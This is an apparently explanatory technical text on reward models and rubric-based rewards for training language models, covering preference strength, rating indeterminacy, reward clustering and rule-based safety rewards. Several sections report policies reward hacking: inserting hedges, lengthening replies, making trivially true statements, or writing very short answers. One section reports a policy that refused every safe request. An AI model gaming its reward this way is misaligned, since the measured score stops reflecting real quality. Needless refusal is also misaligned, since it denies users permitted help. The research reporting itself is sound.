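- **Mistakes have to track importance.** Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that people would choose a correction of dangerous medical advice about as reliably as the removal of a typo, so comparisons would assign both the same strength.
- **The developer has to know how mistakes depend on strength.** Zhao and colleagues consider a model in which people choose each response in proportion to its utility. Utilities of 0.02 and 0.01 then produce the same 2:1 split as 0.8 and 0.4, and the loss returns.
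- **People have to share the same utilities, or the developer has to be able to tell them apart.** With mixed users, an even split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal groups strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues point to research in which two comparisons from each person, instead of one, are enough to separate such cases under certain conditions.
- **The data has to include the mistakes.** Whitfill and Slocum note that most datasets have only one comparison for each pair. A reward model can still pool similar pairs, but that works only if it recognises which pairs are similar. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers also replace several annotators' choices with the majority choice, which throws away the signal this reply relies on.

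Bradley-Terry scores therefore do contain some information about strength, but a developer can't check from the comparisons alone whether it is the right information.

### Asking about strength directly

Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgments. The annotators reported that naming an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. Noise would not help with new pairs, so the amounts reflect more than noise. The size of the improvement is less informative, because only the first model was trained to predict amounts of money.

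Adding a few scores to comparisons may be enough to limit distortion. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which this keeps distortion below a fixed limit, and the number of scores needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest a remedy that makes the labels coarser, which is to tell annotators to call a tie unless one response is significantly better. In the example with three prompts, suppose a difference has to exceed 0.3 to count. Double-checking then ties with answering directly on the first two prompts and beats it on the third. If double-checking were worth only 0.1 on prompt 3, the two strategies would tie on every prompt. The original comparisons could not distinguish these two cases, but the coarser labels can, because a tie now means that the difference is small. They warn that this will work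 only for tasks where such a rough idea of success is good enough.

### When two verdicts are defensible

Yes-or-no verdicts on single responses lose information in a different way. For example, the criterion "the steps are easy to follow" does not specify the reader. Medicine instructions may be easy for a nurse to follow and hard for a tired parent, so an annotator could reasonably answer "yes" or "no", but the form accepts only one answer.

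Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this situation rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because one person can see the case for both answers. The paper distinguishes a forced choice, where the annotator picks one option, from a response set, where the annotator marks every option that could reasonably apply. For a yes-or-no criterion, the response set can be "yes" alone, "no" alone, or both.

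Here are three invented groups of annotators whose forced choices are identical:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| only "yes" is reasonable | 65% | 50% | 5% |
| only "no" is reasonable | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| both are reasonable | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| what the last of these pick when forced | – | "yes" half the time | always "yes" |
| recorded "yes" verdicts | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| annotators who would accept "no" | 35% | 50% | 95% |

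In the first group, people disagree about a criterion that each of them finds clear. In the third, nearly everyone would accept "no", but most chose "yes" out of habit or politeness. A reward model trained on any of these groups would learn the same 65%. More annotators would not help tell the groups apart, because the recorded share mixes what people believe with how they choose when they could go either way.

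Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that annotators know what to pick when several options are reasonable. For a yes-or-no criterion, that can mean adding "maybe" and telling annotators to use it whenever both answers are defensible. The "partially" verdict in *RLBFF* would not serve this purpose because it is defined differently. It describes a response that meets part of a criterion, but a response can be uniformly good and still leave the criterion open to two readings.

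### How forced choices change which judge looks best

Before using a language model as a judge, developers usually check how often its verdicts match people's. With forced choices, this check can understate or overstate agreement. If people and the judge would both accept either "yes" or "no" as reasonable, but people tend to pick "no" and the judge tends to pick "yes", they will seem to disagree. Another judge may match people's picks but differ considerably from them in which answers it would accept as reasonable.

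Guerdan and colleagues examined this on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with eight commercial language models as judges. They asked each model for forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. The models differed widely in how they settled unclear cases. On one task about the fluency of summaries, the researchers estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. The estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

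The share of annotators who would also accept the label they didn't choose can change a practical decision. Suppose 20% of annotators call a comment toxic and 80% call it not toxic. If a tenth of the second group would also accept "toxic", then 28% of all annotators find that label reasonable. If half of them would, the figure is 60%. A moderator who removes comments when at least half of annotators find "toxic" reasonable would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

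On the toxicity task, the choice of validation method nearly reversed the ranking. When the researchers compared forced choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh out of eight. When they used response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* includes a ninth model and reports a loss of up to 31% from choosing a judge by forced choices. But on one task about whether a sentence follows from another, the judge that ranked first on a forced-choice measure was also the best in use.

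The human response sets in these experiments were simulated. The existing datasets had only people's forced choices, so the researchers assumed a rate at which people would also accept the other option, and varied it over the range they had estimated for the judges. The experiments show that the ranking of judges can depend heavily on this rate, but they don't establish the actual rate for people. At low assumed rates, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full distribution of verdicts instead of the majority verdict, did almost as well as response sets. The gap widened once the assumed rate passed 20% to 30%.

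Developers can measure the rate themselves by collecting both a forced choice and a response set for a small sample of items. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to correct the remaining forced choices and select judges almost as good as those selected with response sets for every item. The correction assumes that people who find the same options reasonable also choose between them in the same way, which may not hold for annotators with different training.

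A clearly defined tie is the equivalent of "maybe" when annotators compare two responses. Without a tie option, annotators who see no difference must still pick a winner. If they choose by length or formatting, a reward model can learn to score equally good responses differently.

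## When a coarser reward trains a better model

Viswanathan and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, call a reward model oversensitive when it gives different scores to equally good responses. To fix this, they group the scores into a few levels before the optimiser uses them, without retraining the reward model.

### Ranking responses and recognising ties

Most tests of reward models can't detect oversensitivity because they assume one response is always better. The top reward models agree with the annotated preferences 94% of the time on RewardBench and 84% on its successor, RewardBench 2. To measure what these figures don't capture, Viswanathan and colleagues define two quantities. Let u be the true quality of a response, r its reward, and a and b two responses to the same prompt. The tolerance ε is the largest gap between two scores that still counts as a tie.

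- discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that u(a) > u(b))
- specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that u(a) = u(b))

Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. A larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability, because it also hides some real differences. At zero tolerance, accuracy over all pairs is a weighted average of specificity and discriminative ability, so a benchmark without ties measures only discriminative ability.

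Their example prompt, "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", has several correct answers. The table treats seven of their eight answers as one GRPO group. The scores come from Skywork V1, a leading reward model, and the last column shows what the advantages would be if correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0.

| Answer | Correct? | Score | Advantage from the score | Advantage from 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
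| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | +1.39 | +0.63 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 | +1.34 | +0.63 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 | +0.52 | +0.63 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 | −0.38 | +0.63 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | −0.81 | −1.58 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 | −0.87 | +0.63 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 | −1.20 | −1.58 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the women's doubles together, but their scores are 6.5 points apart. Cabal and Farah won the men's doubles, yet GRPO would make both answers less probable and would penalize Farah more than Sock, a wrong answer. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25% on the eight answers.

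A policy trained on these scores might learn to name Djokovic every time, which is still a correct answer. But it might also learn to favor whatever feature earned Djokovic the higher score, perhaps fame, even on prompts where fame has nothing to do with being right.

### Which differences should reach the policy

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy improves slowly when the reward model gives its responses very similar scores, so a more accurate reward model is not always a better teacher. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the differences in score matters more than their size, because differences between good and bad responses help the policy but differences among equally good ones mislead it.

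GRPO makes the second kind of spread more harmful because it divides by the group's standard deviation. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this in image generation. Reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores, GRPO magnified the gaps, and the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves a similar result for language-model agents. When every attempt in a group fails and only a small extra reward separates them, GRPO magnifies those tiny differences to full strength.

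The remedy in *Pref-GRPO* replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it beats. But this doesn't make nearly identical images tie. If a model ranks eight of them in strict order, their win rates run from 0 to 1 and their advantages from −1.53 to +1.53, however small the real differences are. The method can still help if, as its designers argue, comparing two similar images is more reliable than scoring each one alone.

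Removing the division by the standard deviation would make small score gaps affect training less. It wouldn't fix the Wimbledon scores, where two correct answers can be 18 points apart and Farah scores below a wrong answer.

### Why a threshold can beat the raw scores

Viswanathan and colleagues assume that people can distinguish only a limited number of quality levels, so that true quality is a whole number. They write the reward as

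r = s × u + d + η

where s is the distance between neighbouring classes of quality, d is a constant, and η is the error. The error differs between responses, but it isn't random in the usual sense. It might be a bonus for famous names, for example, which a policy can learn to exploit. To simplify the arithmetic, let s be 1 and d be 0.

Suppose the error is always between −0.5 and 0.5. The argument then has four steps:

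1. If a is at least one class better than b, their errors differ by less than 1, so a always scores higher. At zero tolerance, discriminative ability is perfect.
2. Two equally good responses almost never have exactly the same error. At zero tolerance, specificity is therefore 0.
3. If the errors spread evenly over the whole range, specificity at tolerance ε is ε(2 − ε). Discriminative ability between neighbouring classes is 1 − ε²/2.
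4. The average of the two is ½ + ε − ¾ε². It peaks at ε = 2/3, where it equals 5/6.

| Tolerance | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Suppose there are only two classes, bad (0) and good (1). Bad responses score between −0.5 and 0.5, and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5. If a developer replaces every score above 0.5 with 1 and the rest with 0, good responses always beat bad ones and responses in the same class always tie, so discriminative ability, specificity and their average are all 1.

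The ceiling of 5/6 favors the raw scores because it assumes the best possible tolerance. GRPO has no tolerance and acts on every gap, so the first row of the table describes it better. However, the average weights both quantities equally, and a developer may care more about separating good responses from bad ones.

### How much the assumptions contribute

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that quality falls into separate classes. If the classes' scores form bands that don't overlap, a perfect threshold must exist, though someone still has to find it. If quality is continuous, hardly any two responses are equally good, and every threshold treats some responses of different quality as equal. Medicine instructions probably fall somewhere in between, since two clear and correct versions may be equally useful, but a dose can be wrong by any amount.

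The 5/6 figure also depends on the errors filling the whole gap between classes. If the errors stayed between −0.25 and 0.25, the scores of equal responses would differ by less than 0.5 and those of unequal responses by more than 0.5. A tolerance of 0.5 would then give the raw scores a perfect average too.

The threshold also has to be in the right place. If good and bad responses are equally common, moving it by more than 0.18 in either direction lowers the average below 5/6. A threshold through the middle of the good class gives half of the good responses a 0, and the average falls to 0.63.

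Real scores are more likely to overlap, so Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse errors that follow a bell curve. They prove that the midpoint threshold still has a higher average than the raw scores at any tolerance below 1 and any amount of noise. But it is no longer perfect. Here are the results at zero tolerance if the standard deviation of the errors is half the distance between the two classes:

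| | Raw scores | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| good response scores higher than bad | 92% | 71% |
| good and bad responses tie | 0% | 27% |
| bad response scores higher than good | 8% | 3% |
| equally good responses tie | 0% | 73% |

The threshold removes about two thirds of the reversals, which train the policy in the wrong direction, but it also hides more than a fifth of the differences that the raw scores got right. By the theorem, this tradeoff is worthwhile if both quantities count equally, but only training a policy can show whether it is worthwhile in practice.

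### Grouping scores without knowing the classes

A developer doesn't know how many classes a prompt has or where they begin. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate this separately for each group of responses, with a method they call reward clustering:

1. Run the reward model four times on each response, each time randomly switching off 2% of its internal units. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout, and the spread of the four scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
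2. For each pair of responses, calculate the probability that their true rewards are within a distance Δ of each other. The calculation treats each reward as a bell curve with the estimated spread.
3. Merge responses into groups, as long as every pair within a group has a probability above a cutoff p*.
4. Order the groups by their mean scores and give them whole-number rewards in that order.

For Skywork V1, the researchers set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8. If the standard deviation for every Wimbledon answer is 2, the rewards for Hsieh and Strýcová have a 0.89 probability of being within 10 points of each other, so the two can share a group. For Strýcová and Cabal, the probability is only 0.10. The method ends with two groups, with Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh getting the higher reward and Cabal, Farah, Sock and Hingis getting the lower one.

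This removes the false differences between the top three, but it also ties two correct answers with two wrong ones. Cabal's advantage falls from −0.38 to −0.87. Grouping can only merge scores that are already close, so it can't correct a reward model whose bias is larger than the difference between right and wrong answers.

Uncertainty can also only prevent ties in this method, which is strange because an unsure reward model might be expected to produce more of them. If two responses have identical scores and each has a standard deviation of 8, their probability of being within 10 points is 0.62. That is below the cutoff, so they stay in separate groups and get different rewards. Much of the benefit may therefore come from Δ alone. Grouping scores by a fixed distance without dropout would test this, but none of the baselines does so.

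The researchers chose Δ and p* for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts. Grouping made GRPO training take 15% longer on average.

### The trade-off on a benchmark

In RewardBench 2's Ties subset, each prompt has one or more correct answers and at least three wrong ones. Viswanathan and colleagues rescaled the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance to 10% of their spread, the value that worked best for the raw scores in most cases.

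| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, raw | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 |

The average of the two measures rose for all four models. GRM gained the most specificity but also lost the most discriminative ability. This loss looks worse on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to a prompt to outscore every wrong one, so even one tie between a correct and a wrong answer counts as a failure. GRM's accuracy on this measure fell from 83.3% of prompts with raw scores to 35.3% after grouping.

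Making the scores coarser did not help by itself. When the researchers split each prompt's scores at the median, the average of the two measures was lower than with raw scores for all four reward models. A median split assumes half of the answers are good, which is rarely true.

### A planted preference for hedging

The researchers built a false difference into two reward models to see what a policy does with it. They used prompts with precise instructions, such as a required format, where a program can check whether a response complies. Most training pairs contrasted a correct response with an incorrect one. The rest contrasted two equally correct responses, one confident and one hedged with words such as "possibly" and "maybe", and the researchers labelled the hedged one as better. These hedging pairs made up 10% of the training pairs for one reward model and 20% for the other.

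With 20%, the policy trained on raw scores first improved at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more. In one example, it answered a riddle correctly at step 32, but by step 112 it was inserting "possibly" throughout its explanation. The policy trained on grouped scores still hedged a little, but kept its accuracy and settled on a sensible answer. With 10%, raw scores also hurt accuracy, though the hedging was less obvious.

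Clipping the most extreme scores, a simpler remedy than grouping, worked well at 10% but failed badly at 20%. This suggests that the benefit of grouping does not come only from removing outliers.

The experiment shows the mechanism clearly, since the researchers knew which preference was false. It is also a favourable case for grouping, because they made correctness the dominant preference. In the Wimbledon example, by contrast, the bias is sometimes larger than the reward for being right.

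### Training with real reward models

For a more realistic test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the four reward models and no checker. Half of the 60,000 prompts involved mathematics or precise instructions, and the rest came from ordinary chatbot conversations. They tested each reward model with two strengths of KL penalty on three benchmarks, which gives 24 comparisons between raw and grouped rewards. Each result is the mean of three runs.

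The researchers report that grouping improved 10 of the 24 results by more than one standard deviation and made no significant difference to the other 14. Chance alone would probably produce only one or two such improvements. But the 24 comparisons are not independent, because they come from eight training set-ups, each tested on three benchmarks.

The scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, show where the gains come from. The model scored 47.2 before training.

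| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, grouped | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Grouping helped most where raw scores had made the policy much worse than it was before training. It recovered most of that loss but still left the policy below 47.2. With Skywork V1, where raw scores already worked, grouping added at most 1.6 points. On this benchmark, grouping seems to limit the harm from a poor reward model more than it improves results from a good one.

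The results for Skywork V2 also weaken the claim that grouping never hurts. With the strong penalty, the mean fell from 51.6 to 33.4. The standard deviation of 28.3 fits two runs near 50 and one near zero, and the researchers confirm that one run failed. That policy answered the worked examples in the test prompt instead of the question. The researchers note that policies trained on raw scores sometimes failed in the same way. But a one-in-three failure would matter a great deal to a developer who trains only once, and the rule for counting regressions is too lax to catch it, because a collapsed run also widens the spread, which makes the drop statistically insignificant.

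With the weak penalty, the same reward model's result fell by 2.3 points, more than either standard deviation. This drop doesn't count as a regression because the two ranges overlap. Skywork V2 also gained the least specificity from grouping, which fits the theory, but four reward models are too few to establish a pattern.

All these experiments used the same base model and training algorithm. The researchers also acknowledge that grouping could slow learning and lower the best performance a policy can reach.

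### Discrete rewards in other projects

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in a chatbot for emotional companionship, whose responses no program can check. They fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model, on preferences between empathetic replies. It picked the better reply in 98% of test pairs. But when they trained a policy on its scores, the policy's replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps, because the preferred replies in the reward model's training data were usually longer.

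Comparing each new reply with a fixed reference reply delayed this reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. The comparison was turned into either a continuous reward, the estimated probability that the new reply was better than the reference, or a discrete reward, which was 1 if WorldPM scored the new reply higher and 0 if not. The discrete reward worked better and delayed the hacking further.

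A likely reason is that a reply with a 90% chance of beating the reference can still raise its continuous reward by growing longer, but not its discrete reward, which is already 1. But a reply that loses to the reference can still raise its discrete reward with extra length, which may be why the problem was only delayed. Zhang and colleagues show the delay in training curves but don't quantify it.

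*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a binary reward to reduce false statements. A language model compared each response with a set of retrieved documents, and the response earned 1 if the model found no conflict and 0 if it found any. The main alternative was VeriScore, the share of a response's claims that the documents support.

| Qwen3-8B | Before training | VeriScore | Binary reward |
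|---|---|---|---|
| false claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval, a test of general quality | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

The policy trained on VeriScore learned to make vague statements that were trivially true and to add correct but irrelevant facts. The binary reward differs from VeriScore in more than coarseness, because it also judges the whole response at once and gives full marks for "I don't know". Two further tests separate these factors. Converting VeriScore to a binary reward with a cutoff at 0.5 still lowered general quality, so making a poor measure coarser did not fix it. When the original verifier gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. This second test is closer to a direct comparison of coarse and fine rewards, and the coarse reward did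 better.

The policy could hack even the binary reward. When the KL penalty was too weak, it wrote very short answers, which contain few claims that could be false.

### When coarsening removes a real difference

If a fine-grained reward is accurate, coarsening it can produce a worse model. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained three policies to draw a box around an object in an image. One policy's reward was the overlap between its box and the correct one, which a program can calculate exactly. The other two had binary rewards, which gave 1 for an overlap above 0.5 or above 0.75. All three did equally well when an overlap of 0.5 was enough to pass. On stricter tests, the policies with binary rewards fell behind, because they had earned the same reward for a barely acceptable box as for a nearly perfect one. Sampling more boxes per image didn't help. The binary and continuous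 versions used different training algorithms, which may explain part of the gap.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Hybrid Reinforcement* that an imperfect fine-grained reward can also help. They trained policies on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker and a reward model. The checker sorted responses into correct and incorrect, and the reward model's scores varied the rewards within each group. On problems whose answers are hard to verify, the policy trained with both scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

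Differences within a class can be worth keeping, despite the advice to remove them, when the checker mislabels correct answers. The checkers that Tao and colleagues tested recognised only 10% to 68% of the correct answers to such problems, so the "incorrect" group contained many correct responses. The reward model could give these a higher reward than the real mistakes, so the differences it added within the group partly reflected true quality, which a policy should learn from.

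### Fine labels and coarse rewards

This is consistent with the evidence that finer labels can improve a reward model, because unbiased errors in the labels mostly cancel out during its training. The errors that remain in its scores follow patterns, such as a preference for length or hedging. Taking more samples from the policy doesn't average these errors away and gives the policy more chances to find them. Grouping the scores keeps the policy from exploiting some of them.

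The thresholds in *Beyond Binary Preferences* suggest one way to combine fine labels with a coarse reward. The paper's ordinal reward model gives every response a continuous score and uses thresholds to divide the difference between two scores into grades, although Viswanathan and colleagues call ordinal reward models structurally identical to grouped ones. The range for the middle grade, "no preference", is an estimate of how large a gap people ignore, which Δ is also supposed to capture. A developer could learn that distance from thousands of graded comparisons instead of setting it with 13 handwritten prompts, if the annotators could choose a tie. Neither paper tests this combination.

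## Rubrics used directly as rewards

A reward model learns what people care about from labelled examples. Developers who can already state what they want can instead write a rubric and have a judge apply it to every response during training. Human judgment then enters mainly through the wording and weights of the criteria, so a few hundred labels, or none, can replace thousands.

### Rule-based rewards for safety

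An early use of rubrics as rewards came from OpenAI, which wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely and answer all others. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some annotators who ranked responses about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which does not help users in other countries. Correcting such a bias often requires new labels, whereas a change to a written rule applies to every response at once.

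The researchers broke their safety policy into yes-or-no criteria, which they call propositions. Examples are that a response contains a short apology, refuses the request, or uses judgmental language. Rules then sort responses into classes according to these verdicts. In simplified form:

| Class | If the policy should refuse | If the policy should answer |
|---|---|---|
| ideal | refuses without judgmental language | answers and is helpful |
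| less good | refuses with judgmental language | answers but is unhelpful |
| unacceptable | answers | does not answer |

The full system has five classes, including separate ones for nonsensical responses and disallowed content.

A refusal can be ideal or unacceptable depending on the request, so a moderation model identifies which requests are dangerous. People agreed with its labels on 85% of the prompts it marked as safe to answer and 90% of those it marked for outright refusal.

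The judge gives each proposition a probability of being true, and the system multiplies these to get a probability for each class. Suppose a response to a dangerous request has a 0.95 probability of refusing, 0.05 of answering and 0.2 of using judgmental language. Its class probabilities are then about 0.76 for ideal, 0.19 for less good and 0.05 for unacceptable. A weighted sum turns these numbers into a reward:

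total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is the probability of a proposition or class, and each w is its weight. The helpfulness reward comes from an ordinary reward model. As in *RLBFF*, yes-or-no criteria produce a continuous reward.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, and ranked the responses by the rules. The loss for each pair is:

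max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to a response explaining how to build a weapon and 0.5 to a polite refusal. The loss starts at 2.5 and reaches zero once the rules add at least 2.5 points more to the refusal than to the weapon instructions. Fitting the rules' weights, of which there are about 20, takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the judge's prompts.

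The size of the weights matters because the rules compete with the helpfulness reward. The policy generally refused more safe requests with hand-set class weights than with fitted ones.

For the main test, team members judged responses from three policies without knowing which policy had written them. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the other two columns:

| Policy | No unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
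|---|---|---|---|
| helpfulness training only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| rule-based reward added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The policy trained on human labels was the safest, but it also refused 15% of safe requests. F1 counts both kinds of error equally, but a developer who considers unsafe content worse than needless refusals could reasonably prefer this policy. The rules' lead of 1.3 points over helpfulness training alone is also small, given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The difference was clearer in a larger test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where a separate safety classifier rated 85.7% of responses safe for the helpfulness-only policy, 95.2% with the rules and 98.8% with the human labels.

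Mu and colleagues argue that instructions lose information when they are turned into labels and then into a reward model. Their first attempt with human labels produced a policy that refused every safe request in the test. Annotators had received detailed instructions, but only a third of the safe prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The policy in the table learned from corrected data. The failure illustrates the problem well, but the researchers did not train a reward model on the rules' verdicts, so their comparison changes both the source of the judgments and the way they reach the policy.

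The method also depends on a capable judge. The largest judge was correct on 93.6% of propositions, the next largest on 74.8%, and the smallest on only 43.8%. The criteria also suit safety better than tasks like essay writing, where quality is hard to express as rules. For such tasks, the researchers suggest using the reward model for overall quality and rules for specific requirements.

### A checklist for each prompt

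OpenAI's rules are the same for every request of a given type. In July 2025, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every prompt its own rubric and made the rubric score the whole reward, with no reward model beside it. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for a prompt and puts each in one of four categories, with these weights:

- Essential (1.0): critical facts or safety checks
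- Important (0.7): key reasoning and completeness
- Optional (0.3): useful extra depth or style
- Pitfall (0.9): common mistakes that the response should avoid

There are two ways to turn the rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a separate verdict c on each criterion, 1 for met and 0 for unmet, and a formula combines them:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

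In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. This leaves the weighting of the criteria to the judge.

One of the published rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. In an invented example, Response A calculates 780 correctly and recommends giving all of it, while Response B recommends 150 and explains the danger but shows no calculation.

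| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | yes | no |
| recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes |
| explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | yes | no |
| warns about correcting too quickly | 0.9 | no | yes |
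| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

Response A recommends five times the reference dose and still receives a slightly higher reward. The instructions for writing rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose omission makes the response invalid, but in a weighted average, failing the dose criterion lowers the reward by only 0.19. The ranking also depends on a single debatable verdict. The full criterion about the steps requires them to come before a note about the adjusted dose, and A has no such note. A strict judge would therefore answer "no", which would lower A's reward to 0.38.

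Gunjal and colleagues intend "yes" to be the good verdict on pitfalls, but the published pitfall criterion begins "Does not mention the risks". A judge that read this literally would reward the response that omits the warning. The table above follows the intended meaning.

Yes-or-no verdicts can still combine into a fairly fine-grained reward. The seven verdicts in this rubric allow 34 different scores, so two responses of different quality are less likely to tie than under a single pass-or-fail check.

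When the formula has only one criterion, the weight cancels and the reward is c₁. If that criterion is that the final answer matches a known answer, this is the reward used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A rubric extends this to questions where correctness has several parts and a language model has to judge some of them.

### Rubrics against a single rating

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o mini judged 16 responses to each prompt. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, to test the policies on medicine, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, to test them on science.

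In the main baseline, the same judge read the prompt and response and gave a rating from 1 to 10 without using a rubric. The policy trained with implicit aggregation outperformed this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. Both rewards were ratings on the same ten-point scale, so a finer or coarser reward can't explain the gain.

However, the comparison changes two things at once. The rubrics came from reference answers, which the baseline judge never saw. A smaller experiment separates the two. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, tested on 1,000 others, and varied both the rubric and the access to a reference answer:

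| HealthBench score | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| one rating, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| one rating, guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric adds 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 with one, so a large part of the headline gain may come from the reference answers.

Writing the criteria down before judging seems to help in itself, even when the rubric doesn't pass knowledge from a stronger model, such as o3-mini, to the judge. When GPT-4o mini wrote the rubrics without reference answers and then judged with them, the policy still reached 32.7%. Even rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct led to 31.9%. Written criteria help perhaps because the judge then checks the same things in every response to a prompt.

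HealthBench may favour these policies because it also scores responses with rubrics and because GPT-4o mini judged responses in both training and testing. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is useful evidence because its multiple-choice questions are not graded with a rubric.

The gain varied with the judge. In another medical test, rubrics raised the policy's score by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter judge, 0.1 with a 14-billion one, 0.8 with a 32-billion one, and 2.6 with GPT-4o mini. The researchers conclude that rubrics help judges of every size, and smaller ones most. The result for the smallest judge fits this, but the gains for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter judges are close to zero.

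Implicit aggregation did better overall than the formula, which the researchers call easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. Judging by the two bicarbonate responses, this may be because a judge that gives a single rating can treat a dangerous dose as decisive, whereas in a weighted average other criteria can always make up for it.

### Which parts of a rubric matter

The worst rubric in the main experiments was a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and having no factual errors. It did not cover the requirements of individual prompts. The criteria that pass *RLBFF*'s agreement filter are mostly general too, but *RLBFF* trains a model to apply them instead of relying on an untrained judge.

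Weights made little difference. On the 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a policy scored 37.2% with the full rubric, 38.8% without the category labels, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) found the same for rubrics that score sets of search results. On 2,000 pairs, the judge agreed with people 68.7% of the time without a rubric, 79.3% with one, and 79.0% when every criterion had the same weight. The 0.3-point gap is well within chance for 2,000 pairs.

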